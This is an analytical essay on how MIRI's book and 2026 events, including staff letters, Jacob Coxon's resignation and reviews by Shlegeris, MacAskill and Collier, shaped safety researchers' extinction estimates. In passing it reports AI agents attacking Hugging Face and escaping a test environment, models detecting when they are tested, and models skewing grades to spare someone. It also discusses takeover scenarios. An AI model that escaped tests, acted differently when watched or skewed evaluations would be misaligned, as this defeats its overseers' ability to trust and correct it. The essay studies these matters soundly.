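People who take jobs in AI safety usually hear the founders' case at some point, and some have described how it affected them. Some readers of "Death with Dignity" found it motivating. A more recent account, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes the opposite reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writer already worked for an AI safety organisation and was helping to make a video about the book, but was "distinctly underwhelmed" by it and found it sillier as the work went on. The idea that an AI would decide to escape during an evaluation seemed especially ridiculous.

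At that time the author put p(doom) between 5 and 15 percent, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, the author decided that dismissing the more extreme fears had been a mistake, and blamed that mistake on a lack of technical understanding.

This person had read the founders' argument closely enough to help make a video about it, but it hadn't persuaded them. The attack changed their mind. The book may still have had a delayed effect, because the attack resembled the part of its story that they had laughed at. Someone who had never read about Sable might have seen only a computer security failure. This person became more worried because a premise they had doubted started to look true, not because they deferred to an authority, and that is how persuasion should work.

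Some people also held high estimates before MIRI began to publicise its own. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled answering a survey of alignment and strategy researchers in August 2020, more than a year and a half before "Death with Dignity". They had given 65 percent to outcomes to which they expected many reputable people to give 10 percent, and worried that the answer would make them or the community "seem a bit weird". They gave it anyway, apparently because the survey was anonymous. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that some of the later pessimism was not new and that people had just stopped hiding it. However, the commenter didn't explain where the 65 percent came from, and may have been reading Yudkowsky for years.

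MIRI also brings people into the field directly through a technical governance fellowship. Its fellows are likely to be worried about extinction when they apply, so a high average estimate among them would reflect who applies more than what MIRI teaches.

### The staff letter of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, puts the number above 1,300.

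Both write for Fortune, and neither mentions MIRI in connection with the letter. Lichtenberg writes that the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. Such an event would worry the people who build these models whether or not they had read the founders' book.

The signatories asked for much less than a halt. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, which is closer to MIRI's lesser request, an "off switch". But the signatories and MIRI could easily have arrived at similar ideas separately, since it takes little theory to want a way to slow a fast-moving technology.

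Pachocki is a signatory whose position is far from MIRI's. In a blog post in early September, he wrote that it was risky to race towards AI that builds better versions of itself, and he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. According to Nolan, he also argued that developers need more powerful AI to make its successors safe. MIRI's founders would call that a reason for despair. If their campaign influenced Pachocki, it did not convince him of their view of what can be done.

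### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

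Coxon didn't cite MIRI or give a probability of his own. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated the thread in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which mentions neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories to set the pace, which he thought "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made more feasible. He thought preventing a global race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

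In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had seen no case of Anthropic compromising on safety to beat a competitor, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He was also troubled that models now detect when somebody is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested, but kept his shares in OpenAI. As evidence that the danger was real, he cited industry leaders who have said publicly that they think extinction is possible.

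*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile in Hindustan Times, also covers Coxon's earlier life. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. Meindertsma also read the book before he founded PauseAI. Coxon watched DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top Go player in 2016, was amazed by GPT-3 in 2020, and spent part of his early twenties among London's rationalists. At OpenAI, his colleagues thought of him as an ordinary researcher with ordinary concerns. A friend tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI development if necessary.

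Coxon had heard the argument about ten years before he acted on it, and had lived among people who discussed it a great deal. MIRI had helped to build the rationality community, so its founders influenced him indirectly. The change by 2026 seems to have been that the models were improving quickly and he had little trust in anyone to slow them down. "I'm definitely a doomer," he told his interviewer, if the word means someone who thinks people will die unless they change course. That claim is conditional, like the title of the founders' book, but less specific.

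The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) gives a more hostile account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He thinks Coxon was already a doomer when he joined the industry and timed his exit for the greatest effect, with help from the effective altruism movement. He points out that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. He also repeats a claim that a foundation co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, later a donor to MIRI, gave Coxon a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022, though he admits the exact figure is only online gossip.

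Coxon says he made the decision alone and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they quickly spread his message. This supports part of Goertzel's claim, since organised people did amplify the resignation. But a scholarship from four years earlier is weak evidence that anyone planned it. Even by Goertzel's account, MIRI was not the main influence. He describes MIRI and PauseAI as a harder-line wing of the movement, and reports that Coxon named Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, as his inspiration for what to do next.

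### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he added that current models were not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

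Hubinger has the most direct connection to MIRI of anyone in this episode, because he was a research fellow there before he joined Anthropic. His time there very likely affected how he thinks about alignment, although he did not mention MIRI in the passages that the press quoted. His estimate of "above 10 percent" is harder to interpret, because it gives only a minimum and could mean 12 percent or 90. He is seriously worried, but it is unclear from this estimate whether he shares the founders' near-certainty.

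A figure around 10 percent also has other possible sources. Nolan cites the 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical answer was 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of AI. Many researchers were giving estimates like Hubinger's before MIRI appealed to the general public. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly stresses that he gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower.

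Other researchers backed Coxon too. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in August, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Turner's support is the most telling because he had disputed MIRI's reasoning on LessWrong in 2024, under the username TurnTrout, so deference to Yudkowsky doesn't explain why he finds the fear reasonable.

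The same week, Christiano joined OpenAI's board. Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. This is surprisingly close in form to the founders' conditional claim, given that Christiano had listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. But he wrote that most people could die, while the founders write that everyone will, and he evidently thinks it worth working inside an AI company to improve the outcome.

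As these warnings spread, their details changed. In the Chinese version of Duncan's essay, Coxon warns that AI may destroy humanity by the end of the century, but he had written the end of the decade. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says Hubinger's estimate applies if there is no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, but his widely quoted words do not include that condition. The article also reports an estimate of 70 percent, on the same condition, from Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI. Comparing the two estimates requires knowing whether both men attached that condition.

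### Why so many people noticed

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly a million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Both men had made much the same complaint as Coxon. Hinton, who is far more eminent than any of them, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

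Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen by September because it had turned against the industry for other reasons. Several polling organisations found that opinion on data centres shifted in February and March 2026. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) emphasises the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematics problem. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had dried out by the time Coxon came along.

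MIRI said in 2024 that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, and Lichtenberg writes that the window is now more open than ever. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI. But if the book had been the main cause of this change, Sharma's post in February should have done better than it did, because it came five months after publication, when MIRI's publicity was still fairly fresh. The hacking incidents and much of the public's turn against data centres came between his resignation and Coxon's.

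Goedecke makes the best case for giving the founders more credit. He traces researchers' fears back to the mid-2000s and calls Yudkowsky their "ur-figure". The two explanations are compatible. Yudkowsky may have done a lot to introduce researchers to the idea of extinction twenty years ago, while the events of 2026 explain why the public finally heard about it from them. MIRI's public campaign since 2023 would then matter less to this episode than the small community MIRI had built long before.

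### One source heard five times

Someone who joined the field that autumn would have heard from many sources that the risk of extinction was alarmingly high, and might have treated each estimate as independent evidence.

In an invented example, a student initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. In her first month, five people at a reading group tell her the chance is 95 percent. She thinks a well-informed person is three times as likely to say this if AI will kill everyone as if it won't.

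Her starting odds of extinction are 1 to 9. If she treats the five as independent, she triples the odds for each, multiplying them by 243 in all, and gets 27 to 1, or a 96 percent chance. Then she learns that all five took the number from Yudkowsky and that none of them had checked his reasons. They count as one source, so she should triple the odds only once, which gives 1 to 3, or 25 percent.

The correction would be smaller if some of the five had worked through the argument and been willing to reject it over a serious mistake. Those people would each add some evidence, though less than a stranger who had reached the same figure without reading Yudkowsky. The student can find out by asking people how they got their number and what would change it, since anyone who can only name another person is repeating that person's estimate.

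Published numbers have the same problem. Pause IA, PauseAI's French branch, has its own version of the ranking, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, with many of the same entries, so seeing Yudkowsky near the top of both is no more informative than seeing him there once. Dozens of news reports repeated Hubinger's 10 percent in September, all based on one man's post. Lichtenberg describes how this repetition can reinforce itself in what economists call an information cascade, which works much like Garfinkel's deference cascades but can start from an almost arbitrary event. A belief that spreads this way may still be true.

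The independence of the researchers themselves is harder to judge. In the essay that Huxiu translated, Duncan claims that AI evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to one core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. He wants compulsory declarations of interest, outside oversight and independent replication of results. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter, so the worry has clearly spread well beyond that circle, but many signatories may have read the same few authors. Low estimates can spread this way too, and five engineers who put the risk near zero because LeCun does also count as only one source.

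## 2025–2026: how other safety researchers judged the book and its effect on the field

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may have harmful goals. He had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, and around 2020 he was still making roughly the argument of their book, that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like the present one and kill everyone. He then began to doubt that AI would improve so abruptly. In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for general readers, but thought its thesis was wrong. He had dropped his earlier conclusion when he came to doubt a premise, which suggests that the argument had persuaded him and that he had not just deferred to the people he worked with.

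Other reviewers who take the danger seriously also rejected the founders' near-certainty. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, puts the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, depending on what the term covers. Scott Alexander puts the chance of doom below 25 percent. Neither estimate specifies a time frame. Clara Collier gave no number in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for Asterisk magazine, but said she seriously worries about superintelligent AI.

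The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), wrote that all that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. For the field, the effects of spreading the claim also matter. Shlegeris and Alexander thought the founders' estimate was too high but recommended the book to ordinary readers. MacAskill couldn't decide whether the founders' message did more good than harm.

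### The world in which somebody builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes limit their thesis to superintelligence built with current techniques and sometimes state it without that limit. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the limited version, which he takes to mean that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. He objects when they move from that claim to the unqualified one in the book's title.

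The unqualified version also depends on a claim about what the world will be like when superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris thinks the founders accept that the world may change a great deal before then, but are confident that the changes won't save anyone. Since they take no position on timing, he doesn't think they assume that the world will look much as it does now, either because superintelligence is coming very soon or because weaker AI will change little. By then people may have used powerful AI for years, and researchers may be much more experienced at controlling it and have seen it do real damage. He found almost no explanation in the book of why none of this would help.

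This can make a large difference to an estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent if superintelligence arrives in a world like today's and at 40 percent if it arrives in a much better prepared one. If they consider the two worlds equally likely, their overall estimate is 65 percent.

Commenters on the review disagreed about whether the intervening years would help. One guessed that they would make things worse, because an industry earning huge sums from AI would be harder to stop. Another pointed out that by 2025 AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without much larger economic effects. That should surprise the founders less than it surprises people like Shlegeris and Christiano, who expected AI to transform the world well before superintelligence. Both points are reasons to estimate a higher chance of extinction than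 Shlegeris would, but being nearly certain of extinction requires confidence that nothing in those years will help much.

Shlegeris also has doubts about the conditional version. He thinks the founders' arguments apply much better to a vastly superhuman AI than to one only just smarter than people. He is also unsure that an AI that took over would kill everyone. He expects that a vastly superhuman AI would probably kill fewer people than one barely able to take over, which might have to kill people to get their resources even if it would rather not.

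### Does the argument need a sudden leap?

Collier mainly objected that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, but discuss it in only two sentences of their introduction. She thought their claim that humanity gets one try made sense only if today's systems are too unlike superintelligence for researchers to learn anything from them. AI has so far improved fairly predictably as companies have added computing power and data. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier pointed out that it has spent plenty of time there.

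Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of Collier's essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who also answered Bentham's Bulldog, defended this position in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He noted that Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself much until people have already lost control. He said one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing how little its core argument depends on an intelligence explosion. To defend the claim that humanity gets only one try, he compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. Engineers may have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they still get only one chance to deflect it. He considers current alignment research relevant but insufficient.

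Bensinger, of MIRI's communications team, made a similar point in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He imagined a ruler who gives a general only one new soldier a day and so thinks the general can never stage a coup. There is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's good behaviour before that day doesn't show what he will do after it.

Harms and Bensinger are right that slow progress doesn't by itself give people a second try, but it can make the first much more likely to succeed. An asteroid mission may well work if earlier flights have tested most of its parts, and a ruler who watches the general for years can recruit loyal officers. Collier evidently had this in mind when she replied to Harms that there is no single level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. She expected a wide range of abilities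 at which AI systems outperform human experts but can't take over alone, and thought that what happens in that range depends heavily on how people respond. She credited Shlegeris's review with helping her express this. The exchange moved the dispute from the speed of progress to how much people can learn and do along the way, though it didn't settle how likely extinction is.

Alexander had a related objection to the story, in which Sable becomes dangerous after its makers discover that it gets much smarter when it runs on many more chips at once. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had invented this technique to turn a gradual process into a sudden one. He argued that if they consider such a discovery likely, this is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should defend it. Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had based Sable's jump on OpenAI's o3 model, which had just done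 remarkably well on a reasoning test when they wrote that part.

Shlegeris expected a real company to add chips in smaller steps, if only for practical reasons. A commenter wasn't sure that would help, because a company that goes from 20,000 chips to 200,000 may skip the range in which the AI misbehaves but can't yet hide it. Nobody knows whether only doubling the number each time would be cautious enough. Shlegeris thought a careless company would probably get into trouble either way, so his objection applies more to the story's details than to the danger.

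Bensinger also cited Christiano, who did a lot to popularise the idea of gradual progress. In 2018 Christiano gave a 30 percent chance to an abrupt takeoff. In 2022 he said he might raise it to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he then lost. Bensinger didn't know Christiano's current figure. The lost bet is a good reason not to count on gradual progress, but a 50 percent estimate would not show confidence in an abrupt takeoff.

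### Weaker AIs as assistants

MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argued that people could align a weaker system, use it to help align a somewhat stronger one, and repeat this with a growing supply of AI labour to do the research, so they wouldn't have to align a superintelligence directly.

Bensinger replied by paraphrasing a colleague at MIRI, who had told him that people racing to build superintelligence would make "basically" no progress on alignment with help from AIs that are not yet superhuman. The colleague expected slightly superhuman assistants to be stumped, to mislead people by being confidently wrong, to offer help that plainly failed, or to see that helping was not in their interest. The colleague also thought that an assistant too simple to notice that its goals differ from ours would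 probably be too simple to solve the problem.

MacAskill's plan also has to work at every stage. If there are ten stages and each has a 95 percent chance of going well, all ten go well only 60 percent of the time, or 90 percent if each has a 99 percent chance. However, failures at the early stages are less serious, because people can correct an AI that is too weak to take over. The result therefore depends on a few late stages, and nobody has good estimates of the odds for those.

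In the comments on Shlegeris's review, two people discussed the same question in more detail. One said they had never heard a realistic account of things going well unless people coordinated to delay superintelligence for quite a while. They gave perhaps a 5 to 15 percent chance that people would get lucky and manage it with the help of AI systems. The other described a scenario in which the US government and the leading companies gain several years for safety work and hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, under tight controls. They use it to run experiments until they can trust it, then hand it the work of aligning its successors.

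The first commenter said that a delay of several years was the kind of coordination they had meant. The second accepted that their views were probably closer than they had thought, though the second's scenario needed only about two years. They also agreed that the chance of getting more than a year was only about 25 percent, but still disagreed about what would happen without much delay. The second commenter thought that putting 5 percent of resources into well-aimed alignment work, beyond what is commercially useful, might leave the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent. The first thought it extremely unlikely that an AI improving itself at that speed would end up aligned.

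MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the available measures, including help from AI, extra time and deals with misaligned systems, would be insufficient. A commenter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that they would be enough. Both questions are fair, and someone who can't answer either has good reason to want more caution, but not to put the chance of extinction at 99 percent.

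### Evolution and imperfect alignment

Shlegeris liked the book's comparison between training and evolution, though he thought it left out several differences. MacAskill was less satisfied, partly because developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations. Bensinger agreed that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, and restated the argument without the comparison. He argued that training for success produces a mixture of drives that balance one another only under training conditions, and that today's models show signs of this. In his view, companies' corrections of bad behaviour seem to hide it without removing its causes, so a safeguard may fail when a user switches to Portuguese, for example.

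This version of the argument is better because people can test it. It would weaken if companies learned to make corrections that held in every language and in unfamiliar situations. Neither side needs to settle how closely training resembles evolution.

MacAskill and Bensinger didn't resolve how much alignment a superintelligence needs. MacAskill considers current systems imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically so, and suggested that even a misaligned superintelligence might be safe to live with if it avoided risks and kept its promises. Bensinger answered that a cautious AI might consider it risky to leave people in charge, because they could build a rival. He expected it to keep promises only while it was too weak to break them. MacAskill's response to the possibility that people couldn't make reliable deals with AI was that they should make sure they could. That is a research goal,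 and he didn't show that anyone knows how to reach it.

Collier focused on why the founders' conclusion had survived a large change in technology. She wrote that in 2006 Yudkowsky imagined people designing AI by hand and already expected its values to become alien. He and Soares now expect the same thing partly because developers grow AI instead. She called their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Modern systems learn from human writing, which might make their motives less alien, and their misbehaviour so far has been quite easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people, for instance, because flattery keeps the conversation going.

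A MIRI employee answered this criticism in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky had always argued that alignment would be hard even for a machine whose parts people fully understood, so the move to machines that nobody understands made the problem worse. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency because it explains why the conclusion didn't change, but it doesn't address whether learning from human writing makes alignment easier.

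One critic in the same thread also recalled Yudkowsky writing on Facebook around 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was a more promising route to AGI than deep learning, the method behind today's models. Nobody in the discussion produced the post, and another participant cited a 2008 essay as evidence that Yudkowsky had not favoured traditional symbolic methods. The recollection is therefore too uncertain to rely on. According to Collier, Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted that this was a mistake.

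### How each side misread the other

MacAskill had written that the book's proposal to stop the race was extremely unlikely to happen, might help slower competitors catch up if governments handled it badly, and distracted from more practical work. Bensinger began his reply by seriously misreading this as more or less a call for governments to sit back and let the race continue.

Shlegeris told Bensinger that this summary shocked him, and pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger replied that the phrase might have been a polite way to describe a chance of 1 in 10,000. Shlegeris understood MacAskill's estimate to be about 5 percent, 500 times higher. The founders have good reason to complain that people compare numbers without their conditions, but a number in MacAskill's review would have prevented this long argument.

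MacAskill then cleared up most of it. He wrote that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, that he favoured governments being able to monitor computing power, and that he had worded one sentence poorly. Bensinger had already apologised in case he was wrong, and told Shlegeris that he had been too confident. He still thought most readers of the review would come away misinformed.

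The two men do disagree about what to do now. MacAskill said he kept changing his mind about whether to speed AI up or slow it down now, but leaned towards thinking that speeding it up was mildly good. He reasoned that an early start would stretch out the later, more dangerous period and alert society sooner. His best guess is that once AI can do all AI research, it will make three to five years' progress in one year. He gives a much larger jump a 10 to 20 percent chance.

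The book's limit on chips also caused confusion. Under the LessWrong copy of Bensinger's post, one commenter suggested that MacAskill had read the book as proposing to ban anyone from having more than eight GPUs. Bensinger called that a straw man and expected it to be a common misunderstanding. The book suggests eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring. Collier described this correctly, but wrote that mainstream safety organisations expect such a policy to wreck the global economy. Harms replied that eight such chips cost over $200,000, and that people could keep using the AI tools they already have. They would miss out on potentially large gains from future systems, but that is different from an economic collapse.

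These exchanges show some damage to the field's judgement, since people spent days establishing that they already agreed about a good deal. Shlegeris wrote that when somebody gives a reason why a danger will probably turn out fine, people at MIRI tend to hear a plan that guarantees it will. Bensinger felt that MacAskill had badly misrepresented MIRI and that few people seemed to care. It's hard to blame the book for all of this, because MIRI and its critics had misunderstood each other for years before it came out.

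### Lost allies and lost credibility

MacAskill gave the most concrete example of harm. In 2024 he tried to persuade a very rich person to start funding AI safety. This person took the danger very seriously and could have doubled all philanthropic spending in the field. The conversation went badly because the person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article was a big factor.

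If he is right, that one article may have cost the field more money than MIRI has ever raised. But he was guessing at the cause, and someone who finds stopping AI absurd might have had other reasons not to give. Bensinger's side can also point to people who gave because of MIRI's message, though a donor to MIRI doesn't make up for a lost donor to technical research if technical research is what would have worked.

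MacAskill also feared that readers who believe only a decades-long international ban can save them, and who think no such ban will happen, might conclude that working on AI risk is pointless. He compared this to how some people react to gloomy messages about climate change. He added that this doesn't justify misleading people about one's views. As in the 2024 debate about morale, nobody had counted the people who gave up. Harms works on alignment himself and wants more people to join him, so believing the founders' case doesn't have to discourage research.

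Shlegeris expected a successful book to make Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent as spokesmen for the field. He wasn't sure whether that would be good, because it depended on whom they displaced. He thought they would do worse in unscripted interviews than in writing, and that they sometimes came across to machine learning researchers as blowhards who knew little about recent experiments. He didn't want important officials to take their advice. Transformer's reviewer called the book's prose smug and full of "torturous" sentences, while Shlegeris enjoyed it.

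One safety researcher first thought it would do only slight harm if some readers believed the parts of the book that were wrong. He later wrote that its wrong thesis was a bigger problem than he had realised. He and others who recommend the book have to add that it is overblown and skips important steps, but that the danger is real. Adding this is a minor inconvenience in any one recommendation, but a newcomer who discovers the missing steps alone may decide that the whole field exaggerates.

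So far, however, the book doesn't seem to have made the subject disreputable among researchers. A year after it came out, Hubinger and others at the AI companies were discussing extinction publicly under their own names.

### Loyalty and deference

After the reviews appeared, MacAskill saw people on Twitter saying that the field should unite behind the book and stop disagreeing. He thought this was a bad idea. Collier saw a similar temptation to welcome the book just because it drew attention to AI risk, but she objected that its details matter. For example, the danger from a single AI that improves itself regardless of how many chips it has would require different policies than the danger from many competing systems that become more capable over several years.

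A commenter under Shlegeris's review suspected that the book's critics disagreed with different parts of it and that most of them accepted its core. The commenter compared the reviews by Shlegeris, MacAskill and Piper and found no specific objection that all three shared. The closest was that the book dealt poorly with plans to align AI step by step. Piper also seemed much more favourable to a ban. Shlegeris replied that he had talked a good deal with the other two, that they held similar positions, and that they had emphasised different problems.

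His answer is believable, but it weakens the case for counting the three reviews as independent. People who have discussed a question at length with one another tend to make similar mistakes, as do people who have all read Yudkowsky. A newcomer who finds that several respected researchers reject the book's thesis should ask the same questions about them as about its supporters.

Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, explained in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* why it felt bad to him that LessWrong was promoting the book on its own site. The person who had set up that part of the page replied that most of the best writing is elsewhere, and that it would be sad if LessWrong couldn't promote it. Many newcomers first encounter the arguments about AI on LessWrong, so a book it recommends gains some of the site's authority.

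The MIRI employee in the fundraiser thread wrote that he would rather people evaluated the situation for themselves. Those who do defer, he said, should look at the balance of expert opinion instead of picking out one expert who dismisses Yudkowsky. He found it alarming in itself that the experts are so divided, because physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor.

This is sensible advice, and anyone who follows it will end up well below the founders' estimate, because experts disagree and their average is not close to 99 percent. Another commenter noticed that the employee had mostly defended the claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, which is much easier to accept than the claim that it would kill everyone. The employee said that he believed both claims and that they did not conflict.

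### Did bluntness help others to speak?

Bensinger thinks people lose little by admitting that the race to build superintelligence is incredibly dangerous, even if they prefer a solution other than a halt. He compared the situation to the emperor who has no clothes, arguing that when many people privately see a problem and few mention it, those who speak early do the most good. He argued that people who would support government action only under certain conditions can say so and let others judge whether those conditions hold.

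MacAskill's response gives this some support. After the exchange he wrote, more plainly than in his review, that he found the current situation crazy and wanted the option of a slowdown. Bensinger had accused him of being cagey, but MacAskill denied it and pointed to earlier work in which he had discussed the need to slow down a rapid takeoff. So the argument got him to repeat his views to a new audience, but he hadn't been hiding them. His response is also only weak evidence for Duleba's claim that people at milder organisations privately agreed with MIRI, because his considered view was far from MIRI's.

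Other supporters thought the book would create opportunities for its critics. One commenter recalled that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had increased demand for books on the subject, and expected publishers and interviewers to look for people who disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. Another guessed that one more carefully hedged warning would have a 95 percent chance of changing very little. That figure isn't based on data, but the reasoning explains why someone with a moderate estimate of the risk might welcome a book that takes a more extreme position.

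Shlegeris thought it a shocking oversight that nobody had written such a book earlier. Darren McKee replied that he might have done so with *Uncontrollable*, an introduction to AI risk for general readers, though he had read only 40 pages of the founders' book and admitted he was hardly impartial. Another commenter, who recommended *Uncontrollable* above any other book on AI, had given the founders' book a 75 percent chance of surpassing it, but didn't think it had after listening to the audiobook. Shlegeris hadn't read McKee's book and said he might have to apologise. That even a leading safety researcher hadn't read this more moderate book is some evidence that moderation alone doesn't attract attention.

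Bensinger later said that MIRI cares overwhelmingly more about whether people support monitoring and a possible halt than about whether they put the risk at 20 to 50 percent or much higher. Shlegeris asked, in effect, why the founders had in that case built their book around the stronger claim. He thought reviewers were right to respond to what the book emphasised. In his view, milder claims would have justified most of what MIRI wants, and he would have supported them.

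### Changed minds

Shlegeris, Collier and Alexander reviewed the book, and none reported that it had changed their own estimates of extinction risk. This is unsurprising, because they had known the argument for years. Harms learned something from the book about which premises the argument needs, but he already expected a catastrophe.

Experiments and incidents have had a clearer effect on people who doubted the book. A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. In a later repost, the reviewer admitted that an Anthropic experiment suggested this might be starting to happen. Anthropic asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a bad grade would get the author punished, and 3 percent of the time when told that a good grade would.

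The models apparently skewed their judgements to spare somebody, which looks like wanting something the task didn't call for. This supports the founders' premise that training can produce such wants. But mercy is a very human motive, so the result also fits Collier's suggestion that systems trained on human writing may not turn out so alien.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had a similar effect on the safety worker who had found the book silly. But it didn't settle the dispute between Bensinger and MacAskill, because each can fit it into his view. In Bensinger's view, real companies have one mishap after another and make a minor fix each time, until one is too big to patch. In MacAskill's, experience of a failure that people survive helps them control the next system. In 2025 Bensinger had asked the optimists what result would convince them that their approach wasn't working, and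 how much time governments would then have to respond. If the optimists answered before the next incident, that incident would be much more informative.

MacAskill's objection that a halt is extremely unlikely has held up less well. By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for slower AI development. That is much less than the halt the founders want, and close to what MacAskill said he had favoured all along. Still, a funder who dismissed any talk of slowing AI as a dumb idea in 2024 would have found it harder to do so two years later.
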